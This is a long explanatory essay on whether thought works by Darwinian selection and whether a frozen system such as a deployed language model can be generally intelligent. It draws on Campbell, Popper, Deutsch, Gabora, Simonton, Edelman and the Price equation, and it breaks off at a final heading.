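# Whether thinking is a Darwinian process, and whether a general intelligence can be a fixed system

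## Evolving, learning, self-improving and frozen systems

Philosophers, neuroscientists and artificial intelligence researchers disagree about how evolution relates to intelligence. Few doubt that natural selection produced the human brain. They dispute whether thinking is itself a kind of evolution, in which ideas or patterns of brain activity take the place of organisms, and whether anything generally intelligent must therefore keep evolving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* traces the idea to the nineteenth-century work of Charles Darwin, Herbert Spencer and William James. The opposing view is that intelligence is a mechanism, which engineers could design or train once and then leave unchanged. The question has become more practical since companies began to sell language models, which write text and code and whose inner workings stay fixed after release.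 The answer may also bear on the fear that a machine could improve itself faster and faster until nobody could control it.

Much of the disagreement comes from words that everyday speech uses loosely. When neighbours copy a bread recipe by hand, each copy keeps most of the instructions and adds a slip or a change, and people ask more often for the recipe behind the better loaf. After some decades the recipe has evolved, though perhaps nobody in the village bakes with more skill than their grandmother did. A baker who makes the same loaf every week and comes to judge the dough by its feel has learned, because she has changed while the recipe has stayed the same. Self-improvement is a rise in her general ability, or her successor's, rather than in one skill. It would happen if she took up the habit of altering one thing at a time and writing down the result, so that she mastered every later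 dish sooner, or if she trained an apprentice who learned faster than she does. If each gain made the next come sooner, the self-improvement would be runaway, which many writers call an intelligence explosion.

### The conditions for a Darwinian process

The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith set a strict test for what can evolve, and *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function* (Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands, 2012) applied it to theories of the brain. A unit of evolution must have multiplication, heredity and variation. Multiplication means that it makes copies that can make further copies, so mules and sterile worker ants fail the test even though they are alive. Heredity means that there are several possible kinds of the unit, and each kind produces more of the same kind. Fire multiplies, but its characteristics depend on the fuel and the wind and hardly at all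 on the fire that lit it, so fires never accumulate adaptations. Variation means that the copying is not perfectly exact. A computer file has multiplication and heredity, but if all its copies are identical, selection cannot favour one over another.

Natural selection can begin once some of the inherited differences affect how long the units survive or how many copies they leave. *Evolvable Neuronal Paths*, a paper on how search might work in the brain, illustrates one generation of it with four strings of digits, of which one reads 0111 and three read 0101. The strings copy themselves, enough of them drop out to keep the total at four, and two of each remain. The standard bookkeeping multiplies each type's share of the population, *p*, by its fitness, *w*, and divides by the average fitness of the whole population, *w̄*:

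*p′* = *p* · *w* / *w̄*

The share of 0111 has doubled, from a quarter to a half, while the share of 0101 has fallen by a third, from three quarters to a half. So 0111 must have been three times as fit as 0101.

The same calculation works even when nothing is copied. Suppose two circuits in a brain have a quarter and three quarters of the influence over what an animal does next, and experience strengthens the weaker one until they are level. Their shares have changed by the same formula, but neither circuit has produced another. Fernando and colleagues call a process selectionist if it strengthens some existing variants and weakens others, whether or not it involves copying. The Price equation, a very general formula for selection, covers processes with and without copying. A Darwinian process needs replicators, which are things that are copied and pass their variations on to their copies,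 and the variants must differ in how much they are copied. Fernando and colleagues therefore classify Gerald Edelman's theory of the brain, "neural Darwinism", as selectionist but not Darwinian, because his groups of neurons gain and lose strength but do not reproduce. The distinction matters to them because they think copying greatly changes how efficiently a process can search.

### Three questions about an intelligence

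Evolution might explain how an intelligence came to exist, how it works while it is thinking, or how its successors come about. People often shift from one of these claims to another within an argument.

Philosophers have for some time distinguished how the mind evolved from how it works. Evolutionary epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge in the light of evolution, has two programmes. One explains how brains and senses evolved, and the other explains the growth of knowledge, from an individual's beliefs to scientific theories. Many supporters of the second programme describe that growth as a process of selection too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the two programmes "do not stand or fall together". A good account of how natural selection produced the brain does not by itself justify describing thinking as a process of selection.

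A system that people designed can also work by a Darwinian process. One example is a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds strings of digits and keeps the ones that best solve a problem.

The way a system thinks does not determine how its successors arise. People have children and teach them. A company produces a language model's successor by training a new model, perhaps with much help from the old one, and that work could involve competing variants or a single careful design.

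### Outer and inner algorithms

The machine-learning terms "inner algorithm" and "outer algorithm" help distinguish how a system originates from how it operates. Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence), introduces them with a program that learns to play the arcade game Pac-Man. The inner algorithm plays the game, taking in the pixels on the screen and putting out a sequence of moves. The outer algorithm only edits the inner one, typically by gradient descent, a method that nudges each number in a neural network in the direction that should improve the result. Over many rounds, the play gets better. When the programmers are satisfied, they can switch off the outer algorithm, and the inner one will keep playing as well as before.

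Human evolution seems to fit the same scheme. Natural selection is the outer algorithm, which edits the brain through the genome, and the brain is the inner algorithm, which does the thinking. Selection plays no part in answering a question. Byrnes notes that people don't respond to a hard problem by raising a few generations of descendants who might solve it.

Byrnes prefers a different analogy, in which the genome corresponds to the code that programmers write to train and run the Pac-Man player, learning within a lifetime corresponds to the training, and the way an adult thinks and acts corresponds to the trained player. The programmers play the role of evolution, and the outer algorithm is the brain's learning, which never stops. Without it, Byrnes argues, a person would be like an amnesiac, since even a conversation requires constantly updating what one knows.

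So the whole brain is the inner algorithm on one description and contains both algorithms on the other, which makes it easy for people to misunderstand each other. A person's genome stays the same for life, but the connections between their brain cells change all the time. Someone who cites the genome to argue that a fixed system can be intelligent is talking about something different from a sceptic about fixed systems, who means the connections.

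### How a language model is trained and used

In a present language model, the outer algorithm does stop. The model is a neural network, a very large set of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that controls how strongly one unit influences another. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the weights start out random and training adjusts them bit by bit until the network responds usefully to its input. In pretraining, the longest phase, the network predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Developers then adjust the weights again in post-training, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. A growing share of recent progress comes from post-training, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026 as summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

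All of this happens before release. Afterwards the weights are frozen, and the model works from a context, which is the text and other input it can take into account at one time, such as a user's request, the conversation so far and any attached documents. The network computes the next piece of text from the context, adds it to the context and repeats, always with the same weights. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, by now an old model, could hold about two million tokens (words or parts of words) in its context, or about 25 novels' worth, according to Transformer.

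When a user praises an answer, the model's context changes but its weights do not. When Anthropic's model Claude appears to remember someone from an earlier conversation, it is reading notes from a separate database, much as it would read a file or a web page. The article likens this to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. The software around a model, called its harness, can supply memory, tools and repeated turns, which let the model work through a long task in many steps.

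Companies have reasons to keep the weights fixed. New training tends to overwrite what a network has already learned, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and malicious users could easily corrupt a model that learned from every user's feedback.

### What can be frozen

To call such a system "static" is ambiguous, because it has several layers, and each can hold still while the others change.

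| Layer | In a language model | What "static" means for it |
|---|---|---|
| Program | The code that defines the network and runs it | The rules of computation stay the same, whatever the data |
| Weights | The numbers that training set | Use leaves no trace in the network itself |
| Working state | The context and the network's activity as it computes | Nothing carries over from one step to the next, so the system cannot follow a conversation |
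| Stored notes | Files and databases that the harness keeps | Each new session starts from the same point |

In this dispute, a frozen system is one whose program and weights stay fixed while it is in use. Its inputs, working state and notes can still change. If its working state and notes were fixed too, it could only react to the present moment, and few people would claim that such a system was generally intelligent.

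Some designs fall between frozen and learning systems. Google's Titans architecture, as Transformer describes it, keeps a large core network frozen while a small memory module beside it changes its own weights whenever surprising input arrives. Most of such a system is frozen, but it still learns in the strict sense.

Two papers of November 2026 test the boundary in another way, by having a model alter its own weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) write that a language model "is trained once and frozen" and that improvements from a prompt, a harness or extra computation vanish when the task ends, although a harness that saves notes can carry something over. They gave a model with 27 billion weights its graded answers to practice problems in mathematics, along with tools to inspect the weights, write new values and test the result, and they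 blocked gradient descent. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But the model withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions of this kind, and because every session began from the original weights, no edit built on an earlier one. The weights doing the editing also stayed fixed throughout a session, while the model changed a second version that it could run and test. By the definition above, the editor was a frozen system editing its successor.

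In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) let each edited model write the next edit. In every generation, the current model produced eight candidate edits to itself in separate sessions. A program graded them on 500 problems that the model never saw, and the best candidate became the next editor if it beat the current model. Over five generations, accuracy on a separate test set rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, and the fifth generation brought no gain on the problems used for selection. The improvement is modest, and both papers measured it only on mathematics, so it is unclear whether anything as broad as general ability improved. The experiment's structure is more telling, because it comes close to meeting Maynard Smith's conditions. Variants inherit most of their parent's weights, differ a little and compete to become the next parent, although the model chose its variations with a purpose.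 A lineage of models can therefore evolve, or nearly evolve, while each model is frozen whenever it is thinking.

### Two readings of general intelligence

"General intelligence" has two common meanings, and the case for a frozen system differs between them. One meaning is broad existing skill, so a system is generally intelligent if it can do most of the intellectual work that people do, however it acquired the ability. A frozen model could qualify by having learned enough in advance, and Transformer suggests that today's models may hold more raw knowledge than 100,000 people combined.

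On the other reading, general intelligence is the ability to acquire new skills. The computer scientist François Chollet bases his definition of intelligence on this idea, and Byrnes expects the same ability of an AGI: given a hard question on a topic that perhaps nobody has ever considered, it should work out the relevant concepts and build an understanding of the field. A surgeon who could no longer form new memories might keep all her skills and score well on breadth while learning nothing new. A bright six-year-old would score poorly on breadth but can learn many new skills.

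The second reading does not rule out a frozen system by definition. Through in-context learning, a model can do better at a task because of what is in its context, with no change to its weights. It is an empirical question whether this amounts to acquiring a skill, and how far it can go before the weights have to change.

Five views draw on these distinctions. Donald Campbell and Karl Popper thought that knowledge grows by trial and selection, both in a single mind and in science. William Calvin, and later Fernando and colleagues, looked for patterns in the brain that literally copy themselves. Byrnes expects engineers to design a general learning algorithm without evolutionary search. Others hold that a general mind, however it came about, must keep learning for as long as it is in use. Their opponents reply that a fixed system with a good enough context and notes could be generally intelligent.

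## The view that thinking is trial and selection of ideas

The oldest of the five views holds that people gain knowledge by trying out ideas and keeping the ones that survive a test. In 1855, four years before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain described invention as trial and error. Bain thought invention depended so much on chance that an inventor's only hope was to experiment more. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton recounts in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (2022) that a family friend recommended Bain's book to Darwin, who bought it but never read it. The view therefore does not need an analogy with biology, though many later supporters used one.

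William James drew the analogy openly in his 1880 essay "Great Men, Great Thoughts, and the Environment". He explained social change by two separate causes: individuals originate new things for reasons in their own psychology, and society adopts or rejects those things. James thought new ideas arise in a similar way, as accidents of an unstable brain that experience then confirms or refutes. On this account, what makes a person think of an idea has little to do with whether the idea is good.

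Karl Popper built a theory of science on the same separation. He argued that people learn by starting from a problem, guessing at an answer and then trying to refute the guess. Many philosophers had held instead that people learn by induction, in which repeated observations build up general beliefs in a fairly passive mind. Popper summarised his cycle as P1 → TT → EE → P2, for problem, tentative theory, error elimination and new problem. A gardener whose tomatoes wilt may guess that they need water. If she waters them and they wilt more, she drops the guess and has to explain why well-watered plants wilt, which is a more informative problem. Popper thought every living thing learns this way, and wrote that "from the amoeba to Einstein, the growth of knowledge is always the same". That line opens Gary Cziko's *Universal Selection Theory*, a chapter of a book defending the view.

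### Campbell's argument

The American psychologist Donald Campbell turned this picture into a general claim in a paper of 1960. As Cziko quotes him, blind variation and selective retention is "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A genuine gain in knowledge goes beyond what the learner already knows.
2. What the learner already knows cannot show which step beyond it will succeed.
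3. So the learner has to produce candidates without foreknowledge of which will succeed, which is blind variation.
4. Most such candidates are wrong, so the learner gains knowledge only by testing them and keeping the ones that work.
5. Therefore every genuine gain in knowledge rests on blind variation and selective retention.

Trials can be blind without being random. Cziko imagines a thief with a stolen bank card who tries to find its four-digit code. The thief can try every number from 0000 to 9999 in order, but each attempt is still blind because nothing he knows makes one number more likely to be correct than another. The argument also doesn't require ideas to copy themselves. Campbell required only that something keep the successful candidates, so his process is selectionist but need not be Darwinian in the strict sense.

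The second premise is the weakest, because people seldom behave like the thief. A mechanic who hears a rattle under a car looks at the exhaust before the radio. Campbell replied that such apparent foresight is knowledge gained through earlier selection. *The Principle of Blind Variation*, which follows his later paper of 1974, attributes a person's expectations about a practical problem to the remembered successes and failures of past trials. Some of those trials took place before the person was born. The psychologist Liane Gabora, in *Creative Thought as a nonDarwinian Evolutionary Process* (2005), rejects Campbell's theory but summarises this part of it well. A liking for sugar stands in for the slow and dangerous test of whether a food nourishes, which Campbell called vicarious selection. The liking misleads people where sugar is plentiful and stripped of nutrients, as one would expect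 if it reflects what worked in the past. Ideas can be tested vicariously too, since a person can drop a bad one after hearing what happened to somebody who acted on it.

Campbell treated computer programs in the same way. The Logic Theorist, an early program that proved theorems in logic, looked for steps that made its expression more similar to the one it had to prove. Campbell described this rule as an "already achieved" partial truth, in a passage reproduced in *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* The rule saves much searching, but it misses any proof that must first make the expression less similar to the goal. The participants in that discussion disagree about whether Campbell meant this kind of failure by "blind", which suggests that he used the word loosely.

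The history of biology gives his claim some support. In a companion chapter, *From Providence Through Instruction to Selection*, Cziko quotes the observation that whenever something in biology resembled learning, scientists first thought the environment instructed the organism and later found a process of selection. The origin of species is the best-known case. Scientists also once thought the body shaped each antibody to fit its invader. They now think it makes a great variety of antibodies and multiplies those that happen to fit.

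But Cziko lists cases in which one thing comes to fit another without any trials. A locksmith can push a blank key into a lock and cut it along the marks the lock leaves. A computer gains a new ability when someone copies a program onto it. Neural networks trained by gradient descent are another case, though Cziko, writing in the 1990s, thought them brittle because one could get stuck at a mediocre solution and have to restart from different random weights. Even so, he concludes that Campbell goes too far if he means that every such mechanism works by selection now. That leaves the claim that the mechanisms themselves, such as the locksmith's craft or the copied program, came from earlier trial and error.

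If foresight is the stored result of past selection, Campbell has explained where a mind's abilities come from. This is a much weaker claim than saying that thinking is itself trial and selection, because a mind with a large enough store might answer many new questions with hardly any blind trials of its own.

### Deutsch on creativity

The physicist David Deutsch applies Popper's theory to artificial minds in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), starting with imitation. Someone who watches a neighbour cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling has to guess what each action is for before he can usefully copy it. Most of his first guesses will be wrong, so he also needs a way to correct them.

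Many researchers would suggest Bayesian updating, a rule for shifting confidence between hypotheses as evidence comes in. Deutsch thinks it inadequate because it can only fine-tune or choose among guesses that someone has already made. An observer who has considered only that the neighbour is making a bowl or a toy can use the rule to favour one of them, but not to come up with the idea that he is making a fire. That takes creativity, and Deutsch adds that criticism does too. He infers from Popper's argument that all thinking entities, "human or not, biological or artificial", must create explanations in fundamentally the same way. The inference is plausible at a very general level, because ignorance limits a machine as much as a person. But it leaves open how the guessing works, and the mechanisms might be very different in a brain and a computer.

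Deutsch also makes a more unusual demand, that a thinker be able to change its own goals. He argues that programmers have improved chess programs since 1948 by narrowing the search ever further to moves likely to lead to checkmate. An artificial general intelligence could also decide in the middle of a game to play for the most interesting position, or it could invent another game. Deutsch regards goals as ideas like any others, which a thinker revises as part of the search. He therefore expects that anyone building such a system will have to stop defining a testable objective and training the program to meet it. Developers train current language models in roughly that way, so in his view their method cannot produce a thinker.

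Yet Deutsch does not require the program to change. He says we can assume without loss of generality that it is deterministic, meaning that the same starting state and inputs always lead to the same result. Such a program can keep the same code forever while its data grows, so his view allows fixed code but not fixed ideas and goals. He does not say whether the changes must reach a neural network's weights or whether changes to working state and stored notes would be enough, and most of the dispute about frozen systems is about this question.

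Deutsch also separates thinking from biological evolution more sharply than Campbell did. In *The Deutsch Files III* (2024), Naval asked him whether people just search faster because their mental mutations are better directed. Deutsch answered that human guesses are explanatory and so can leap over gaps. A lineage of animals can acquire wings only if every intermediate animal can survive. It cannot evolve a defence against asteroids, because large impacts come millions of years apart and exert no steady selection pressure. An engineer, by contrast, can propose a new kind of tailplane in one sentence and reject paper wings without building them.

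### Whether ideas compete in the head

Gabora thinks that even the broad version of the view misdescribes thinking. In biologists' mathematical formulation, selection acts on several distinct variants that exist in the same generation and face the same test. She argues that thoughts do not come in generations. Suppose someone thinks "It is raining", and the candidates for his next thought might include taking an umbrella to work, why earthworms come out in the rain, and the first line of a song. Once he has considered the umbrella, he cannot return to his original state of mind, so the earthworms face a slightly different test. If every candidate changes the test for the next one, Gabora says, there is never more than one candidate to select from.

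Campbell would have answered that the competition happens below the level of awareness. Gabora replies that people sometimes notice themselves choosing between alternatives, and at other times feel they are gradually sharpening one vague idea. She also doubts that the brain stores ideas as separate, ready-made patterns that could compete, since remembering something is closer to rebuilding it. In her view, an artist is selecting when deciding which finished paintings to exhibit, but not when working out an unclear idea for a painting.

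Gabora's argument works well against applying the mathematics of natural selection to a train of thought. It is weaker against Campbell, who needed only that people try things and keep what works. Someone comparing two plans on paper can go back to the first after reading the second, and their standards may not have changed enough to make the comparison meaningless. Gabora accepts that the conditions of selection are always changing a little in biology too.

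In *An Analysis of the ‘Blind Variation and Selective Retention’ Theory of Creativity* (2011), Gabora raised the problem of expertise. Natural selection explains why black moths become common on black trees only because the mutations behind the colour were not already biased towards black. If they had been, the bias would explain most of the change. Experts' ideas are heavily biased towards what is relevant, because their memories link items that share features. A problem therefore calls up relevant knowledge even when nobody has connected the two before. Gabora concludes that creative people produce a few possibilities intelligently rather than many blindly, and that these few are more likely to work than ones produced by chance.

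Gabora and Simonton tested their views against Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*, of which 45 survive with numbers and dates. Simonton separated out 79 figures and asked people to put them in the order that best showed progress towards the finished painting. The participants largely agreed on the order, which showed that Picasso had not moved steadily towards the result. One sketch, which he never used, has a mother carrying her dead child up a ladder. Simonton took the detours as a sign that Picasso was generating ideas blindly. Gabora objected that Picasso may have learned something from the ladder that he needed for the final version, so the sketch could have been progress even though it looks like a step back. She also pointed out that Darwin's theory explains why organisms become better adapted, which makes a lack of steady improvement strange evidence for it. Both objections seem fair,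 and we cannot tell from the sketches alone how much Picasso foresaw.

### Blindness as a matter of degree

Simonton has conceded part of this. He now says that he was wrong to call Campbell's theory Darwinian and to equate blind variation with random variation, neither of which Campbell had done. In *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (2013) he suggested that the argument had lasted half a century because neither side had defined creativity or blindness. He proposed to describe every idea by three numbers between 0 and 1:

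- *p* is the probability that the idea comes to mind at the start.
- *u* is how useful it finally proves to be.
- *v* is how much the thinker knew about its usefulness beforehand.

An idea is blind to the extent that *v* is low. Its creativity, *c*, is its originality times its usefulness times its surprise:

*c* = (1 − *p*) · *u* · (1 − *v*)

An idea might be unlikely to occur to its author (*p* = 0.1), turn out very useful (*u* = 0.9) and look beforehand like a reasonable hunch (*v* = 0.5). Its creativity is then (1 − 0.1) × 0.9 × (1 − 0.5), or about 0.41. When a mathematician solves a quadratic equation with the standard formula, *p*, *u* and *v* all equal 1, so the creativity is zero. Simonton also defines "sightedness" as *s* = *p* · *u* · *v*. An idea with *p* = 0.5, *u* = 1 and *v* = 0.5 scores 0.25 on both measures. Simonton uses this example to show that an idea can be guided and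 blind at once.

So expertise can reduce blindness without eliminating it. In Simonton's account, James Watson used molecular models to find out how the four bases of DNA fit together. He knew that one of four combinations had to work but not which, so *v* was about a quarter for each. If he had used Chargaff's rules, which describe the proportions of the bases, he would have had much less to try.

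This answers the objection that the theory ignores expertise, but it does not fully answer Gabora. When *v* is high, the thinker's knowledge explains most of the success and selection explains only the rest, so calling the whole process "blind variation and selective retention" overstates selection's role.

### Ideas as replicators

Some people take the comparison with evolution more literally than Campbell did. *Natural Evolution at the Level of the Individual Mind* (2025), a preprint that has not passed peer review, describes a mind as a population of ideas, each with a share of influence that grows when its fitness is above average. Its equation also has terms for ideas that turn into others, arrive from outside or fade from memory, but it would hold even if ideas never reproduced. The paper reports no measurements of anyone's thinking, and it acknowledges that mental mutation tends to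 follow goals and expectations.

Dennis Hackethal, who works in the tradition of Popper and Deutsch, claims that ideas reproduce. In his "neo-Darwinian theory of the mind", ideas are replicators that compete to become more common in a person's head, and copying errors supply new ones. Ella Hoeppner, a sympathetic critic with the same background, responds in *Some Criticisms of the Neo-Darwinian Theory of the Mind* (2021). She points out that a mind could keep one copy of each idea with a number attached, and raise the number whenever the idea would have copied itself. This mind would behave identically and use much less memory. She adds that the first self-copying ideas to appear in an ancestor's brain would have crowded out useful ones, like a cancer. Her substitute would have to produce new variants in proportion to the numbers, but if it did, copying seems to explain nothing more. Whether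 copying would help a brain search is a separate question that depends on how neurons work.

Hoeppner's main objection also applies to her own substitute. Popper's followers think that criticism means finding a contradiction between ideas and trying to resolve it. For example, someone who believes that all swans are white and sees a black bird that looks like a swan notices the conflict, and may revise the rule or doubt that the bird is a swan. Copying with errors could produce new guesses, but Hoeppner sees no reason why competition for space would make a mind look for contradictions. An idea might spread just as well by being catchy or by discouraging questions.

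The same gap exists in Campbell's theory, because "selective retention" needs something that does the selecting. Earlier selection may have produced people's standards of criticism, as Campbell could argue, but this does not explain how a mind applies them to an idea that is new to it. Deutsch treats criticism as creative, which seems right as a description, and he acknowledges that there is no theory of artificial general intelligence yet.

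### What the view commits its holders to

Campbell's argument implies that no method of thinking can avoid mistakes once it goes beyond what the thinker or the thinker's ancestors already discovered. It also implies that a mind that makes discoveries must be able to produce candidate ideas, test them and keep the results, so at least one layer of the mind must change. But the argument does not require the ideas to copy themselves or the program to change, and a system that saves its successes in a file would retain them in Campbell's sense. Deutsch's followers must also deny that a system with an unchangeable goal could be a general intelligence, however well it performed.

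Simonton admits that the claim now looks tautological. Creativity includes surprise by definition, and surprise is the same quantity as blindness, so a fully foreseen idea cannot count as creative, whatever the evidence. Cziko noticed a similar problem in Campbell's statement that new knowledge "of necessity" involves groping in the dark. Cziko answers that the broader claim has real rivals, since people could conceivably gain knowledge through prayer or by passively absorbing regularities from experience. That is true, but a supporter can describe almost any success as partly blind, or trace its foresight to some earlier trial. If *v* = 0.95 still counts as a little blind, we learn almost nothing about how people make discoveries from the statement that every discovery involves some blindness.

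Simonton derives two testable predictions from the claim about how much blindness there is in creative thinking. The less people know in advance, the more candidates they should have to try, and the quality of successive candidates should rise and fall unpredictably, so that people often go back to one they had set aside. Single cases cannot show whether the claim is true in general. Elizabeth Bishop left more than a dozen heavily marked drafts of her poem "One Art", which fits the claim, but a poet who wrote a masterpiece at one sitting might just have guessed well by luck. In 2022 Simonton was still calling for somebody to assemble a large, representative sample of well-documented creative episodes. If highly creative people usually got their best ideas on the first try, he says, the theory would be false as a general account of exceptional creativity. Gabora's view implies that they should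 need few tries and do better than chance on each.

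## The view that patterns evolve inside the brain

Campbell's argument depends on people trying ideas and keeping the ones that work, but it doesn't specify what happens in the brain as they do so. Gerald Edelman and Jean-Pierre Changeux proposed that experience selects among groups of brain cells, or among the connections between them. William Calvin made the stronger claim that patterns in the brain may copy themselves and evolve, perhaps while a person works on a single problem. The evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry and his co-workers later developed this idea.

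### Edelman's groups and Changeux's connections

Edelman was an American biologist who shared the 1972 Nobel Prize in medicine for work on the structure of antibodies. He modelled his theory of the brain on the immune system's selection of antibodies. His book *Neural Darwinism* (1987) begins with the embryo, where genes constrain how brain cells divide, move, connect and die but do not settle every detail. As a result, even genetically identical animals grow differently wired brains. Each brain ends up with a large stock of neuronal groups, sets of tightly connected cells that mostly fire together.

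After birth, several groups of neurons may respond to the same sight or sound, some better than others. Experience strengthens the synapses (the connections between cells) in the groups that respond well, so those groups are more likely to respond next time. Other groups weaken. Edelman added that groups in different regions signal back and forth, which coordinates their responses to the same object. He regarded the irregular wiring as an advantage, because when two differently built groups can do the same job, one may work where the other fails.

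Changeux, a French neuroscientist, had published a related theory with two colleagues in 1973, called selective stabilisation, which concerns single connections. A growing brain first produces more neurons and synapses than it will need. At this stage a synapse can still become permanent or degenerate. Activity stabilises the useful synapses, and much of the surplus disappears. Szilágyi, Zachar and colleagues (2017), in *Breeding novel solutions in the brain*, say that experiments have since confirmed such selection in the developing brain.

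Changeux later applied the idea to adult thought. He supposed that neurons fire spontaneously in many short-lived groups, which he called pre-representations, and that the brain stores a group when it resonates with something the person perceives. He also suggested that groups could recombine to produce new hypotheses. Fernando and colleagues object that he never explained how a useful property of one group would survive the recombination. Changeux and Stanislas Dehaene later helped build a model of the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The model held one pattern of activity at a time and replaced it at random when it did badly, while reward adjusted the connections. Fernando and colleagues doubt that a child could learn a language by such a random walk.

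### Crick's objection and Michod's defence

Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and later turned to neuroscience, attacked Edelman's book in a 1989 review. He granted that strengthening a connection resembles multiplying an immune cell. But he argued that experience would then be selecting synapses, and that a theory of synaptic selection "would describe almost all theories of neural nets". He also thought Edelman's simulation did not show selection among groups, because it started from a confused mass of connections and ended with fairly distinct groups. He suggested calling the process "group formation".

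Later work strengthened his first objection. In 2003 Sebastian Seung described a synapse that releases its chemical signal at random and becomes more likely to release it again if a reward follows. In 2011 Yonatan Loewenstein showed that a family of such learning rules makes an animal's choices follow the formula biologists use to describe how the shares of competing types change. If so many ordinary learning rules fit the mathematics of selection, we learn little about the brain from hearing that it works by selection.

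The evolutionary biologist Richard Michod defended Edelman. In natural selection, organisms differ in how well they suit their environment, so they reproduce at different rates, which changes how common each type is. In Edelman's theory, neuronal groups differ in how they first respond to a stimulus, so their synapses change differently, which changes how likely each group is to respond again. Michod was surprised that Crick could find no worthwhile analogy between the two. Fernando and colleagues think Michod and Crick were using "selection" in different senses, and they use an equation to separate those senses.

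### The Price equation

George Price worked out his equation in 1970 to describe selection of any kind:

*w̄* Δ*z̄* = cov(*wᵢ*, *zᵢ*) + E(*wᵢ* Δ*zᵢ*)

- *zᵢ* is some measurable trait of unit *i*, *z̄* is its average over all the units, and Δ*z̄* is the change in that average from one step to the next.
- *wᵢ* is the unit's fitness, the factor by which its weight in the population grows or shrinks, and *w̄* is the average fitness.
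- cov is the covariance, which is positive when units with more of the trait tend to be fitter.
- Δ*zᵢ* is the change in the trait of unit *i* itself, and E takes the average over the units.

Suppose two neuronal groups respond to a flash of light, one with 10 electrical pulses and the other with 20. They are equally likely to respond, so the average response is 15 pulses. Reward then multiplies the weight of the 20-pulse group by 1.5 and that of the 10-pulse group by 0.5, which gives an average fitness of 1. The covariance is the average of fitness times trait, minus the product of the two averages: (0.5 × 10 + 1.5 × 20)/2 − 1 × 15 = 2.5. If neither group changes its own response, the last term is zero and the average rises by 2.5 to 17.5. Calculating the new average directly gives the same result, since the groups now respond 25% and 75% of the time, and 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 20 = 17.5.

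Now suppose experience also rewires the stronger group so that it gives 22 pulses. The last term becomes (0.5 × 0 + 1.5 × 2)/2 = 1.5, and the average rises by 4, to 19. Selection between the groups accounts for 2.5 of this rise, and change within the stronger group accounts for the other 1.5. In these terms, Crick's complaint about group formation is that the groups in Edelman's simulation changed so much that selection between them explained little. Fernando and colleagues concede the problem but think the equation describes selection among the groups well enough once the groups have settled.

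Price told a friend that his equation describes choosing a radio station by turning a dial as readily as it describes biological evolution. So Michod was right that the mathematics of selection applies to Edelman's groups. But the equation only adds up the result of one step. Calculating the next step requires the new fitnesses and the new distribution of traits, which the equation doesn't provide, so it cannot explain how a brain would search for anything.

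Maynard Smith's conditions come closer to describing a procedure, but Edelman's groups don't meet them, because nothing in his theory lets one group acquire another's wiring. Fernando and colleagues conclude that Changeux's account of development doesn't meet them either, because it has only one long round of growth and one of pruning, and evolution needs many generations. But adult brains keep gaining and losing synapses, so repeated rounds are possible. In 1998 the neuroscientist Paul Adams proposed that a strengthened synapse has replicated, and that a new synapse onto a neighbouring cell is a mutation. This is closer to Darwinian evolution, although the two "copies" in a strengthened synapse stay together, whereas a parent and its offspring normally separate.

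### What copying adds to a search

Copying matters most when there are far too many possibilities to try. A protein is a chain built from 20 kinds of amino acid, so there are 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible proteins of length 100. Nobody could make more than a tiny fraction of them, but nobody needs to, because many different chains do the same job. For RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, researchers first estimated that a random pool of 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ molecules of length 100 would have an even chance of containing one that performs a particular simple function. Fernando and colleagues say later work raised this estimate at least tenfold. In simulations with copying, mutation and selection, a population of about 10,000 RNA molecules typically found its target within about 100 generations. That is about a million molecules, at least ten thousand times fewer than in the random pool. The comparison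 is rough because the figures come from different studies, whose targets may not have been equally hard to find.

Fernando and colleagues explain the advantage of copying with robots looking for the highest peak in a mountain range. A lone robot takes a step and goes back if the new spot is not higher, so it can easily get stuck on a minor hill. Many robots working separately get stuck on many hills. Giving the higher robots more of the available steps improves the search, but the others remain where they are. Edelman's theory describes a search of this kind. If the higher robots can also call the others to join them, the others copy their positions, and the whole population can explore around the best place any robot has found.

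They tested this on a harder problem. A simulated robot with a camera had to approach a white triangle and ignore a white rectangle while the lighting varied widely. They compared several search methods for designing the robot's controller, each of which could test 8 million candidates. One method copied good controllers to neighbouring places on a grid, and it reached the maximum score of 1.0 in all 85 runs. The same method without copying, in which better controllers only got more of the tests, averaged 0.38 and never passed 0.51. Hill-climbing from random starting points averaged 0.15 at best.

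The result does not show that copying always works better. In 1994 a simple hill-climber beat an evolutionary program on a problem that should have suited evolution, and Fernando and colleagues accept that hill-climbing may do as well wherever the peaks are smooth and easy to reach. They also admit that nobody has fully explained why copying helps. They did not test gradient descent, the method used to train today's neural networks, so we cannot tell whether evolution would have beaten it.

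Copying also preserves the original while a variant is being tested. Van Belle argued in 1997 that a neuronal group loses its earlier form when it changes, which would reduce Edelman's theory to random search. Fernando and colleagues think this criticism is too strong, because systems such as Seung's synapses improve without keeping any record of their earlier states.

The robot experiment also bears on Ella Hoeppner's suggestion that a mind could keep one copy of each idea and attach a number to it. If the mind uses the numbers only to direct more effort to good ideas, her substitute resembles the method that averaged 0.38. It could do better if variants of a good idea took the places of poor ones, but then information would pass from one place to another, which is what Fernando and colleagues mean by copying.

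### From Calvin's hexagons to copied circuits

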